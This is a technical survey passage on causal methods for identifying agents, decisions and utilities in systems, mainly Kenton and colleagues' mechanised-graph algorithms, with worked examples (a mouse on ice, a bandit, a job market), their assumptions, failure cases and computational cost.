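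In general, when a modeller leaves out a decision, the variables it directly affects are labelled as decisions instead, and when she leaves out a utility, its direct causes are labelled as utilities. The recommender from the previous section makes users extreme if extreme users click more, and leaves them moderate if extreme users lose interest in the site. A modeller who left out the post would see opinions adapting to whatever earns clicks, and would mark the user's opinion as a decision. The diagram would then attribute the recommender's choice to the user.

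Leaving clicks out of the diagram makes opinion the utility, as if the system wanted extreme users for their own sake. The diagram then wrongly predicts that the system would keep producing extreme users after such users stopped clicking. The shorter diagram holds only while the omitted link from opinions to clicks stays the same. A modeller should therefore keep any variable whose mechanism might change between the analysis and the system's use.

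### Folding repeated learning into one diagram

Leaving out variables is sometimes right. A learning system acts many times, and a diagram of every round would be unreadable. Kenton and colleagues show how to compress such a diagram, using the example of a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses an arm of a slot machine (X) and receives a reward (U).

Suppose there are two rounds and two arms, and the left arm always gives a reward of 1 and the right arm 0. The algorithm picks its first arm at random. In the second round, it repeats its choice if the reward was 1 and switches if it was 0. The full diagram has the chosen arm and the reward for each round, plus their mechanisms. The reward rule in round one influences the first reward, which influences the policy in round two.

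The first step is to marginalise the arm and reward of round one, which means removing them and averaging over their values:

P(x₂) = Σ P(x₁) P(u₁ | x₁) P(x₂ | x₁, u₁), summed over x₁ and u₁

In round two, the algorithm pulls the arm that pays, whichever arm it tried first. The influence that used to pass through the first reward becomes a direct arrow from the round-one payout rule to the round-two policy.

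The second step merges the two payout rules into one variable and the two policies into another. Observing the merged policy means observing the round-two policy, while setting a merged variable means setting its value in both rounds. This gives a small static diagram in which the arm influences the reward and the payout rule influences the policy. The arm comes out as the decision and the reward as the utility, as expected.

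The arrow from payout rule to policy is legitimate, even though the reward comes after the choice, because the algorithm learned about the payouts in an earlier round. With a real learner, one would measure the policy after many rounds, once it had stabilized.

The compressed diagram no longer shows that the algorithm pulls the worthless arm half the time in round one, so the rounds should stay separate if a bad first pull could hurt someone. The compressed diagram also can't represent payouts that swap after round one, a change that would lead the algorithm to choose the wrong arm.

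*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives a formal standard for such simplifications. Interventions in the coarse model must produce the same distributions as the corresponding interventions in the finer one. The merged bandit meets this standard when payouts stay the same in both rounds. The extremeness score fails it because one value of the score corresponds to two values of the finer variable that affect clicks differently.

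### Building a model from parts

A modeller can also divide a large system into parts and model each separately, but then has to decide which variables connect them. In *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, a part can have open inputs, which are variables with no function or probability distribution until another part supplies one. The variables that two parts share form a bridge. So far the method covers only one agent.

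For example, a consumer lives for two periods and decides how much to spend in the first. In the simplest model, the first period affects the second only through her savings, so one can solve the second period for every level of savings and then use the answers to solve the first. But if she gets used to a high standard of living, the same spending later will satisfy her less. The model of the second period then has to include her earlier spending as well as her savings.

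Someone who models a recommender one daily session at a time faces the same problem. The bridge has to include the user's lasting opinion as well as the click log, or the model has no path from today's post through that opinion to tomorrow's clicks. Even with opinion included, solving tomorrow's session first may not work. The paper guarantees that it works if the bridge is d-separated from the later utilities, given the later decisions and what the agent observes when making them. That condition fails here because the recommender cannot observe opinions directly, so the path from today's opinion to tomorrow's clicks stays open.

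A part of a model may also contain a decision but no utility. In another of the paper's examples, one part covers the division of savings between a safe and a risky asset, while the utility arises in another part, where the consumer spends the money. If someone studied the investment part alone, the last variable would be the rate of return, so the return would look like the goal.

Suppose the safe asset returns exactly what the consumer invests, and the risky one either doubles the investment or leaves a fifth of it, with equal probability. The risky asset returns 1.1 times the investment on average, so an agent that maximised expected return would put everything into it. Now suppose the consumer has savings of 1, lives on them alone, and has a utility equal to the logarithm of her spending. Putting everything into the safe asset gives her a utility of 0, while putting everything into the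 risky one gives her an expected utility of about −0.46, so she prefers the first. The return does matter to her, but a model that treats it as her utility wrongly predicts that she will put everything into the risky asset.

### Does dependence on a frame make agency arbitrary?

Kenton and colleagues call a choice of variables a frame, and accept that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on the frame. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that whether a system is an agent at all depends on "arbitrary commitments".

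"Agency Is Frame-Dependent" starts from a definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. It argues that each condition requires a prior choice, so whether a system counts as an agent depends on all four choices. One could draw the boundary of a learning system around its whole neural network or around only the last few layers, and its optimal policy can differ between the two. Whether the system is the source of its actions depends on the choice of variables, a point the paper takes from Kenton and colleagues. Attributing a goal requires deciding what counts as one, since even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can be described as having the goal of doing so. A fixed policy is adaptive if any change of output counts as adaptation, but not if adaptation requires the policy itself to change.

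Abel and colleagues argue for this philosophically, without formally defining a frame or giving a proof. They also leave open how to choose between frames.

The argument shows that agency is relative to the choice of variables, but "arbitrary" is too strong. Halpern and Hitchcock argue that the choice of variables in any causal model is partly subjective, but once someone has made it, the world determines which equations are correct. Likewise, anyone who leaves out the blueprint and still labels the thermometer a chance node has made a mistake, which an experiment that changes the scale would expose.

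The argument about goals is also weaker against a test that uses interventions. Abel and colleagues note that behaviour alone doesn't determine the reward, and that a reward of zero is consistent with anything a system does. But if the heater started cooling the room, the broken thermostat would still set 20°, whereas a system pursuing a temperature would change its output. The modeller still has to choose which interventions to try and how long to wait for a response, but she can state those choices so that others can repeat the experiment.

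Causal claims that don't involve agency are relative in this way too. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) compares two logically equivalent models of a doorbell, one of which has an extra variable that is true exactly when two others are both true. Adding this variable stops one of those two from counting as an actual cause of the outcome. McDonald argues in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation* that even the accuracy of a causal model is relative to a space of possibilities. Few people would conclude that all explanations of a doorbell's failure are equally good.

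A finding that there is no agent covers only the listed variables, so it needs particular care. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues describe a model in which Mr Jones's only action is to turn on his sprinkler. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency relative to that model, although he can still walk around his garden. A developer could likewise list only a chatbot's replies as variables and correctly find no agent among them, even if the chatbot can also run code. Halpern and Hitchcock say that a lawyer who blames an accident on faulty brakes must be able to justify the model behind the claim, and that the other side must know what counts as a legitimate attack on it. For the chatbot, a legitimate attack would be to add the code it runs to the variables and repeat the test.

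## Testing which variables are decisions and which are goals

Once a modeller has chosen the variables, experiments can show which of them are decisions and which are utilities. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. They contrast a firm that sets a price with a rock that happens to block a pipe.

Suppose a firm's product costs $5 to make, and the firm can charge $10 or $15. It would sell 100 units at $10 and 40 at $15, so it charges $10 and earns $500 instead of $400. If customers become less sensitive to price and 80 of them would pay $15, the higher price earns $800, and a firm that knows this will raise its price. A rock blocking a pipe may be exactly the right size to stop the water, but it would not grow if someone widened the pipe. Before anything changes, both the price and the rock's size look ideal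 for their effects, so an observer can't tell which was chosen for its effect.

### Other ways to recognise an agent

The idea that agents act for reasons comes from Dennett. Under his intentional stance, it makes sense to treat something as an agent when doing so helps predict its behaviour. This leaves open how much the predictions must improve and what they should be compared with.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the idea into a calculation. They record a system's inputs and outputs and compare two kinds of explanation. A device explanation gives a rule that turns inputs into outputs. An agent explanation gives a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. Each kind is a weighted mixture of many particular rules or goals. If both kinds start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

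P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

Orseau and colleagues discuss three examples from Dennett. A falling stone is easier to explain as a device, because a desire to reach the ground would not explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since the rule "heat when it's too cold" and the goal "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. The neural network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo is easier to explain as an agent, because "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than a list of its weights. They also tested the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Some of its paths fitted the goal of reaching a balloon, and others fitted a simple rule for reacting to whatever was in front of it.

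Kenton and colleagues read this as a definition by compression, in which an agent is a system whose behaviour can be described more briefly in terms of a goal. They object that compression can't help when a system has only a few possible behaviours. The formulas from the grid experiment support this objection. Suppose a mouse looking for cheese faces the same choice between left and right ten times and always goes right. The device and agent explanations both give this behaviour a probability of 1/11, so the probability that the mouse is an agent stays at one half, and would still be one half after a thousand trials.

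Their other objection is that the method uses only the system's actual behavior, so it may classify an accidentally optimal system, such as the rock, as an agent. The rock is not a very convincing example, because "it stays where it is" describes its behavior at least as briefly as any goal would. A complicated rule that happened to be optimal would be a better example.

Bayes' rule can still detect adaptation if someone supplies data from before and after a change. Suppose the experimenter moves the cheese to the left after five trials, and the mouse learns of this and goes left in the other five. The hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese still gives its behaviour a probability of 1/11. The hypothesis that it is a device with a fixed tendency to go one way or the other gives only 1/2,772, so the evidence now favours agency by 252 to 1.

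Orseau and colleagues' method needs only a record of behaviour, but it assumes that someone has already identified the system and its inputs and outputs. Kenton and colleagues' method starts from a list of variables and identifies which of them an agent controls, but the investigator has to be able to change how those variables affect one another.

Kenton and colleagues also compare their definition with several informal ones. Researchers in cybernetics, the mid-century study of control and feedback, described agents as systems that adapt their behaviour to achieve an objective, which is very close to the causal definition. In economics and decision theory, an agent selects a policy to optimise an objective. This is also consistent with the causal definition, but the economist has to know in advance who the decision-maker is and what it wants. Alex Flint, a safety researcher, defines an optimising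 system as a part of the universe that moves predictably towards a small set of target states. His definition doesn't separate the agent from its environment. He suggests checking whether the system can be redirected towards other targets, but intervening on almost any variable would change where the system ends up.

Safety researcher Richard Ngo sets a much higher standard for goal-directed systems, including self-awareness, planning and flexibility. The causal test requires none of these directly, so it can count very simple systems as agents. Scott Garrabrant describes agents as ways for the future to influence the past through the agent's model of the future. The causal definition makes this idea concrete, because how an action produces its consequences influences the policy that selects the action.

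### Before or after the policy is chosen

A system can adapt to a change only if it learns of it in time. Hammond and colleagues therefore distinguish pre-policy from post-policy interventions. Agents can take a pre-policy intervention into account because it happens before they choose their policies. A post-policy intervention happens afterwards, and the agents keep the policies they have.

A job market example in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning* (Fox, 2024) shows how much this can matter. A worker gains 5 from getting a job. Going to university reduces a hard worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2. The firm can see whether a worker has a degree but not whether they are lazy. It gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. Suppose half of all workers are lazy.

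In one equilibrium, nobody goes to university, and the firm hires everyone without a degree but would reject anyone with one. Its policy of rejecting graduates doesn't lower its payoff because none apply. Suppose the government sends every worker to university. If it does so after the firm has fixed its policy, the firm rejects them all, and the workers' average payoff is −1.5. If the firm knows beforehand, it realises that half of the graduates will be hard-working. Its average payoff is then 0.5 from hiring them and −0.5 from rejecting them, so it hires them, and the workers' average payoff is 3.5.

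*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the distinction to cases where each agent knows about only some of the interventions. For example, the firm might hear about the government's plan while a rival firm does not.

Hammond and colleagues use a graph that includes mechanism variables to represent both pre-policy interventions, which set a mechanism, and post-policy interventions, which set an object-level variable. Arrows can run from other mechanisms into a decision rule, because agents choose their policies based on how the world works and what other agents will do.

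These arrows violate a common assumption in causal modelling that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. The assumption is reasonable for physical laws. Countries differ in how much of their land is high up, but the effect of altitude on temperature is the same everywhere. But a firm's pricing rule changes with its customers' behaviour. Kenton and colleagues conclude that methods relying on independent mechanisms are unsuitable for data from systems that contain agents. They give sociological data and data from reinforcement learners during training as likely examples.

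The test of agency relies on pre-policy interventions, since a system can't show that it would adapt unless it has a chance to. The experimenter can tell a person what has changed. With an animal or a learning algorithm, she can use repeated trials, provided that the learner changes its decision rule only between trials. To test a change to a mechanism, she makes the change in every trial, as with the bandit algorithm, and measures the decision rule once the behaviour has settled. To test a change to an object-level variable, she makes it in a single trial after that point.

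### The mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. Its new position is X. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The utility U is 1 if the mouse finds the cheese and 0 otherwise. Arrows run from D to X and from X to U.

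A mouse that goes right can find the cheese in two ways. It can reach the right-hand square when the cheese is there, or slip to the left when the cheese is on the left:

Right: pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70
Left: (1 − p)q + p(1 − q) = 0.225 + 0.075 = 0.30

The optimal policy is to go right. Subtracting one line from the other gives the advantage of going right, which is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), or 0.40 here. The advantage is positive when p and q are both above one half or both below it, and negative when only one is above it. Moving either parameter across one half therefore reverses the best choice, while moving both across leaves it unchanged.

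| Chance of reaching the chosen square (p) | Chance that the cheese is on the right (q) | Chance of cheese after going right | Chance of cheese after going left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

When p is 0.25, the ice usually carries the mouse to the opposite side, so a mouse that wants to end up on the right should set off to the left.

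The parameter p belongs to the mechanism of X, and q to the mechanism of U. The mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule. If an experimenter changes q from 0.9 to 0.1 in every trial, the mouse learns to go left, so there is an arrow from the cheese mechanism to the decision rule. If she changes p from 0.75 to 0.25 instead, the mouse also learns to go left, so there is also an arrow from the position mechanism to the decision rule.

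If she uses the new cheese distribution for only one trial, without warning, the mouse still goes right and has a 0.30 chance of finding the cheese. She would see no change in its decision rule and might wrongly conclude that the mouse was no more an agent than the rock.

Her interventions must also give the mouse a better chance of cheese if it changes direction, because otherwise its failure to adapt isn't evidence against agency. Changing q from 0.9 to 0.6 is too small a change, since going right still gives a 0.55 chance of cheese. If she leaves q at 0.5, both directions are equally good whatever the value of p, so changing p can't test whether the mouse adapts.

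### What the mouse wants for its own sake

The mouse adapts to both the ice and the cheese, but it wants only the cheese. Kenton and colleagues test for this difference by cutting the links between object-level variables and seeing which responses remain. They cut a link by changing the mechanism of the variable it points to, so that this variable no longer depends on its direct causes. The intervention has to be pre-policy because the mouse needs to learn that the link is gone.

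To test whether the mouse values its position for its own sake, the experimenter cuts the link from position to cheese, for example by giving the mouse cheese in half of all trials, wherever it ends up. She then changes p from 0.75 to 0.25. Both directions give a 0.5 chance of cheese before and after the change, so the mouse keeps its decision rule. It had adapted to the ice earlier only because its position affected whether it got the cheese.

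The cheese variable has no outgoing links to cut. The mouse still changes direction when q changes, so its response to the cheese mechanism doesn't depend on anything downstream of the cheese.

The experimenter then has to check that the mouse changes direction because of what its choice leads to. She cuts the link between its choice and its position, perhaps by carrying it to the right-hand square in 75% of trials whatever it chooses. Whichever direction it chooses, it now finds the cheese with probability 0.70 when q is 0.9 and 0.30 when q is 0.1. Its choice no longer affects its chance of finding the cheese, so it stops responding to q.

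An arrow between mechanisms that passes both tests is a *terminal edge*. More precisely, an arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if

- the mechanism of V still responds to the mechanism of W in some case where W no longer affects its children, the variables directly downstream of it; and
- the mechanism of V stops responding to the mechanism of W whenever V no longer affects its own children.

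The arrow from the cheese mechanism to the mouse's decision rule meets both conditions. The arrow from the position mechanism fails the first one.

*Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a short account for a general audience, describes terminal edges using only the first condition. The second condition is needed to exclude coincidental responses. Suppose the machine that widens the pipe always chips the rock. The rock's size then responds to the pipe's width, but it would do so even if the rock lay where it could not affect the flow. The edge is therefore not terminal, and the rock is still not an agent.

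A mouse that likes the right-hand square and doesn't care about cheese would give different results. Cutting the link from position to cheese makes no difference to this mouse. When p falls to 0.25, it sets off to the left so that it will slip to the right. Both mice go right under the original settings, but for this one the arrow from the position mechanism is terminal and the arrow from the cheese mechanism disappears.

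### From experiments to a labelled diagram

Algorithm 1 carries out these tests for every variable. Its input is a set of results showing how the variables behave under interventions, and its output is a mechanised causal graph with the terminal edges marked. It works as follows:

1. Take two variables, W and V, from the full list of object-level variables and mechanisms, and hold all the others at fixed values.
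2. Change W and check whether the distribution of V changes. If it does for any choice of the fixed values, draw an arrow from W to V.
3. Repeat this for every ordered pair. The mouse example has six variables and so 30 ordered pairs.
4. Check that no arrow runs from an object-level variable to a mechanism and that every object-level variable has exactly one mechanism. If either check fails, stop and report an error.
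5. For each arrow between mechanisms, cut the links as described above and mark the arrow if it is terminal.

Holding the other variables fixed separates direct causes from indirect ones. The mouse's choice affects its chance of finding cheese only through its position. With the mouse's position fixed at the right-hand square, the chance of cheese is 0.9 whichever way it meant to go, so there is no arrow from D to U.

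The same precaution matters when there are several agents. In the earlier example of a store and a customer, suppose the customer comes to like the product more. The store raises its price only because it expects him to buy more readily. If the experimenter changes the customer's tastes but keeps his buying rule fixed, the store has no reason to change its price. There is therefore no direct arrow from the customer's tastes to the store's pricing rule, and his satisfaction does not appear to be one of the store's goals.

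This procedure also works when mechanisms influence each other in a loop, as when two agents each respond to the other's policy. However, it may require a great many experiments, because the number of combinations of fixed values grows exponentially with the number of variables. Kenton and colleagues note that more efficient methods of causal discovery could replace it, though these usually require further assumptions. They see particular promise in software simulations, where experiments are easy to run.

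Algorithm 2 turns the result into a game graph without further experiments. If a terminal edge runs from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V, then V is a decision and W is a utility. Every other variable is a chance node. In the mouse example, the only terminal edge runs from the cheese mechanism to the decision rule, so D becomes a square (decision), U becomes a diamond (utility) and X stays a circle (chance). The algorithm then removes the mechanisms, leaving the object-level variables and the arrows between them.

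The algorithm also groups decisions and utilities by agent. It gives two of them the same colour, which represents one agent, if a chain of terminal edges connects their mechanisms. A terminal edge runs from the profit mechanism to the store's pricing rule, and another from the satisfaction mechanism to the customer's buying rule. No terminal edge connects these two pairs, so the game graph has two agents.

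*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) keeps the focus on mechanisms but drops the utility nodes. It defines a utility as a function of the object-level variables, and an agent as a mechanism that responds rationally to such a function. This avoids treating a utility as an effect of variables when it is merely calculated from them. If a recommender maximises the total clicks from three sessions, for example, the three click counts are parts of the total rather than causes of it. The definition also allows different standards of rationality. The paper does not claim that agency consists only of goal-driven, rational behaviour.

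### From a diagram back to predictions

A researcher who already has a game graph can use Algorithm 3 to work out which mechanisms each decision rule should respond to. The algorithm uses s-reachability, a criterion Koller and Milch devised to find which decisions a player has to consider when optimising another decision. Kenton and colleagues apply it to every kind of variable.

To test a variable V against a decision D, the algorithm adds an imaginary extra cause to V. It then conditions on D and everything the agent observes when making that decision. If the imaginary cause is still d-connected to any of the agent's utilities downstream of D, the algorithm draws an arrow from the mechanism of V to the decision rule. In other words, the decision rule should respond to V's mechanism if knowing that mechanism could help the agent predict its utility.

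In the mouse example, an extra cause of position connects to the utility through the arrow from position to cheese, and an extra cause of cheese connects to the utility directly. The algorithm therefore draws both arrows found in the experiments.

It then marks an arrow as terminal if the arrow comes from the mechanism of one of the agent's utilities and a directed path runs from the decision to that utility without passing through another of the agent's utilities. The arrow from the cheese variable's mechanism meets both conditions. The mouse's position is also downstream of its choice, but position is not a utility, so the arrow from its mechanism stays unmarked.

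This makes a hand-drawn diagram testable. In the three-variable recommender, an extra cause of the user's opinion is connected to clicks, so Algorithm 3 predicts that the recommender's policy will depend on how opinions respond to posts. Polarising posts earned the most clicks in one version of the earlier example, while calm posts earned the most in the version where extreme users lose interest in the site. An experimenter could retrain the system on simulated users of each kind. A system that maximises clicks will switch from polarising posts to calm ones. If the site simply shows the newest post first, it will keep doing so after retraining, and the modeller was wrong to draw its choice of post as a decision.

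The predicted arrows depend on what counts as rational. In the job market, a worker knows whether she is lazy, so the share of lazy workers in the population makes no difference to what she should do if the firm's policy stays the same. S-reachability therefore gives no arrow from that share to her decision rule. This result assumes that a rational rule must be optimal even in situations that never occur. A weaker standard only requires the rule to be a best response overall. If there are no lazy workers, a rule can meet that standard even if it tells lazy workers to do something foolish, because the case never arises. Hammond and colleagues show that the arrow should be present for agents who meet only the weaker standard.

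### What the theorems assume and guarantee

Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithms are correct under five assumptions, which they number as follows:

1. Every agent has at least one decision and one utility, and its decisions affect its utilities. The links between decisions and utilities must connect everything that belongs to one agent and nothing that belongs to different agents.
2. Agents maximise expected utility in every situation they could face, whatever the experimenter has done to the mechanisms. This implies that they know about her changes and can adjust to them.
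3. Agents break ties consistently. If several decision rules are equally good, an agent always picks the one that comes first in a fixed order.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way she likes.

The test would fail without the assumption about ties. When the experimenter carries the mouse to its square, both directions are equally good. If the mouse still happened to change direction when she moved the cheese, it would seem to be responding for reasons unrelated to the consequences. The arrow would fail the second condition for a terminal edge, and the algorithm would miss a real decision.

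If the real system is a game that satisfies all five assumptions, Algorithms 1 and 2 together recover its game graph exactly, including the arrows, the node types and the division into agents (Theorem 1).

To prove that the algorithms find every decision, Kenton and colleagues choose a path from a decision to one of the agent's utilities. The experimenter can set mechanisms as she likes, so she makes each variable on the path copy the one before it. The agent then chooses 1 and gets a utility of 1. If the experimenter reverses the last step, so that the utility is 1 only when the variable before it is 0, the agent switches to 0. This switch reveals the terminal edge. To prove that chance nodes are not mistaken for utilities, they remove a chance node's effect on everything downstream. Changing its mechanism then cannot affect the agent's expected utility, so the agent has no reason to respond.

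These proofs show that the experiments recover the decisions and utilities in a system that already contains them. They don't show that whatever the algorithms mark as a decision in some other system really is one. The assumptions are also hard to confirm beforehand, because checking that agents optimise in every situation requires knowing which parts of the system are agents. Hammond and colleagues' framework can represent agents that settle for nearly optimal policies, but Theorem 1 does not cover them.

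If the experimenter only wants to avoid missing a decision, she can manage with less. Kenton and colleagues list four conditions under which Algorithm 2 will find it, although it may also produce false positives:

- The variables must include a utility, or something on the path from the decision to that utility.
- That variable must matter enough to the agent to shape its behaviour.
- The experimenter must be able to change mechanisms in a way that alters the agent's best policy.
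- She must make those changes in a way that allows the policy to respond.

For safety work, this may be the more useful result, because the worst error is to overlook an agent.

By Theorem 2, converting a game graph into a mechanised graph with Algorithm 3 and then back with Algorithm 2 gives the original game graph, provided that the assumptions hold. Theorem 3 covers the conversion in the other order and also requires any mechanism that responds to other mechanisms to have at least one incoming terminal edge. Without this condition, a mechanised graph may show that the mechanism of a chance variable or a utility depends on something else, and the corresponding game graph leaves out this information about incentives.

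In the abstract of their August 2022 preprint, Kenton and colleagues claimed the first causal discovery algorithm for discovering agents from empirical data. The journal version appeared in *Artificial Intelligence* the following year. Its abstract, republished in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), claims an algorithm for discovering the presence of agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". Kenton and colleagues had already acknowledged both qualifications in the preprint's main text, so the new wording makes the method's limits clearer but doesn't mean the method became weaker.

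The phrase "given a set of variables" presupposes that someone has listed the variables and decided which are object-level variables and which are mechanisms. In a comment on the forum post by Kenton and colleagues, Ryan Carey wrote that the definition works well on diagrams where this division is already neat. In a simulator, the programmer can usually make the division by separating what varies within an episode from what stays fixed. A system that changes its policy in the middle of an episode may not allow such a clean separation.

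## Where the test misidentifies agents

Theorem 1's guarantee does not apply to a system that breaks any of its five assumptions, but the algorithms still return a game graph with no sign of the problem. Kenton and colleagues work through two games that break the first assumption, which requires the links between decisions and utilities to connect all of each agent's decisions and utilities without connecting those of different agents. In both games, Algorithm 1 finds the right mechanised graph, but Algorithm 2 labels it wrongly.

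### A human and a robot with one goal

In an assistance game, a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences without knowing what they are. The human knows her preferences, θ, and makes two decisions, H₁ and H₂. The robot sees what she does and makes two decisions, R₁ and R₂. All four decisions affect a utility, U, that the human and the robot share.

Algorithm 2 groups decisions by following terminal edges. All four decision rules respond to U's mechanism for its own sake, so each has a terminal edge from that mechanism. These edges connect the human's decisions to the robot's, so the algorithm gives all four decisions the same colour. It identifies every decision and the utility correctly, but treats the human and the robot as one agent.

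In a smaller game, a human and a robot each make one decision. The human wants tea or coffee, with equal probability, and presses one of two buttons. The robot sees which button was pressed and brings a drink. U is 1 if the drink is the one the human wanted and 0 otherwise. A single agent choosing both policies would assign each button a different drink and earn 1. Two agents can also earn 1, but they can get stuck. If the human always presses the left button and the robot always brings tea, they earn 0.5 on average, and neither can improve on that by changing policy alone. Someone who relied on the merged diagram would have no reason to expect this outcome.

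A partly shared goal causes the same error. Suppose the robot also wants to keep its battery charged. The shared utility still connects the robot's decision rule to the human's, so Algorithm 2 would list battery charge among the goals of one merged agent, and the human would appear to want it too.

When the test merges the human and the robot into one agent, a single colour covers decision rules that depend on each other in a loop. The robot's best response to a button depends on what the human means by it, and the best button for her to press depends on how the robot will respond. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a condition called sufficient recall might separate the two. An agent has sufficient recall if its own decision rules don't form a loop. The human and the robot each meet this condition, but the merged agent does not.

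The condition would not settle every case, though. If the robot could see θ, it would bring the right drink whatever the human pressed, so the loop would disappear and the condition would no longer separate the human from the robot. Conversely, a forgetful person who leaves himself notes in a private code has the same loop as the human and the robot, so the condition would count him as two agents.

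### A choice that pays off only through someone else

In the second game, one agent's decision affects only the other agent's utility. Suppose a musician plays in either the north or the south square each day. A food cart owner sells more when she is in the same square as him, but she has to pick a square before she knows where he is. The musician doesn't mind where he plays, but he lives near the north square and wants the cart there.

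The musician's choice on any given day can't change where the cart goes that day, but his choices over many days can, because the owner learns his habits. If he always plays in the north square, she will take the cart there too.

Suppose the musician moves to a house in the south. Algorithm 1 holds the owner's decision rule fixed while it checks whether the musician's rule responds. With her rule fixed, he gains nothing by playing somewhere else, so his rule doesn't change and no terminal edge reaches it. Algorithm 2 therefore labels both his choice of square and his wish for a nearby cart as chance nodes. It labels the owner's decision and her sales correctly, because her choice affects her own utility. If her choice affected only the musician's utility, the algorithm would miss both agents.

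In the mechanised graph, a path runs from the musician's decision rule to the owner's rule, then to her choice of square and finally to his utility. Kenton and colleagues note that his rule can affect his utility along this path, but that their assumptions about optimal play and ties rule out agents who exploit it. They leave open which agents learn to do so. A modeller who finds such a path can repeat the experiment and let the owner adapt. If the musician starts playing in the south after he moves, and the cart follows, he was probably choosing his habits for their effect on her.

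This failure matters for safety because the test could misclassify a system as a chance node if the system influences people by being predictable rather than by any single action.

### Agents that make mistakes or switch for no reason

Theorem 1 also assumes that agents always choose the best policy. *General agents contain world models* (2025), a paper on what capable agents must know about their environment, uses a weaker standard. It defines a bounded agent as one whose chance of reaching a goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

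Large interventions can still reveal such an agent. In the proof of Theorem 1, the experimenter changes the winning choice from 1 to 0. An agent with failure rate δ chooses 1 with probability at least 1 − δ before the change and at most δ after it. If δ is below one half, its behaviour must change.

A small intervention may not reveal an agent. The mouse on the ice reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75. If the chance of cheese on the right falls from 0.6 to 0.4, going left gives the mouse a 0.55 chance of cheese and going right gives it 0.45. A mouse with a failure rate of 0.2 may keep going right, because 0.45 is more than 80% of 0.55, and the experimenter would then find no arrow.

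A system may also fail to adapt because the new task is too hard for it. A large fall in payoff with no change in behaviour is a warning sign of this. To check, the experimenter can train a fresh copy under the new conditions only. If that copy also fails, the original system's failure to adapt is little evidence about whether it is an agent.

Unmotivated switches between equally good policies can also hide a decision, as in the earlier case where the experimenter carries the mouse to its square, or create a false utility. When she cuts the link from position to cheese and then changes the ice, both directions are equally good. But a mouse that still steers for the right-hand square out of habit will set off to the left once the ice usually carries it opposite to the direction it chooses. If it stops changing direction in response to the ice when its choice no longer affects its position,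 the arrow from the position mechanism meets both conditions for a terminal edge, and the algorithm labels the square as a goal. This error can be recognised by the fact that the mouse gains nothing from switching.

Learning algorithms often break ties by chance, depending on how training starts. If two policies are equally good and training is equally likely to settle on either, one run before an intervention and one after it will give different policies half the time. Algorithm 1 compares distributions of decision rules, not single rules, so the solution is to repeat the training many times in each condition. This removes differences due to chance but not those due to habit.

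Another response is to specify how the agent actually chooses instead of assuming it chooses optimally. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* does this with a "rationality relation" for each decision, which describes how the agent picks its decision rule given the other decision rules and the game's parameters. This relation determines which arrows point into the decision rule. The modeller still has to find out which relation fits the system.

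### The cost of testing everything

Suppose a system has n object-level variables and n mechanisms, each with two possible values. There are 2n(2n − 1) ordered pairs of variables. For each pair, Algorithm 1 may have to try every combination of values for the other 2n − 2 variables, so the search for arrows can require

2n(2n − 1) × 2^(2n − 2)

comparisons. For n = 3, as in the mouse example, this is 480. For n = 10, it is about 100 million. If each comparison took a minute, the first search would take eight hours and the second about 190 years. These are worst cases, because the search for an arrow stops as soon as one comparison shows a difference.

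Two values per mechanism is also a low count. A binary variable with one binary cause can depend on it in four deterministic ways, and the theorem assumes the experimenter can impose any of them. Including them all raises the mouse's worst case from 480 comparisons to 2,752.

Making more comparisons also increases the risk of false arrows. With n = 3, each pair needs up to 16 comparisons, and a single difference is enough to draw an arrow. If each comparison had an independent 5% chance of showing a difference that isn't real, a pair with no causal link would get a false arrow 56% of the time across 16 comparisons. The experimenter therefore needs a much stricter threshold, which requires more trials per comparison.

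In the comments on the forum post by Kenton and colleagues, a reader asked how much computation the test needs. Zachary Kenton gave a rough estimate that it grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs does grow at that rate, but the estimate leaves out the combinations to try for each pair. He also suggested merging variables when the test needs too much computation. Going from n = 10 to n = 5 would reduce the worst case to 23,040 comparisons. He expected, without results to support it, that merging would not change whether the test finds any agency at all, though it could change the number of agents and the labels.

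The standard causal discovery methods that are faster than exhaustive search assume that variables don't cause each other in a loop. Kenton and colleagues already require this of the object-level variables, so the faster methods could be used there. Mechanisms can form loops, so they need a method designed for cyclic graphs. Many of the faster methods also treat independence in the data as evidence that an arrow is missing, which assumes that effects don't cancel out or vanish by coincidence. The mouse's response to the ice, for example, vanishes when the cheese is equally likely to be on either side.

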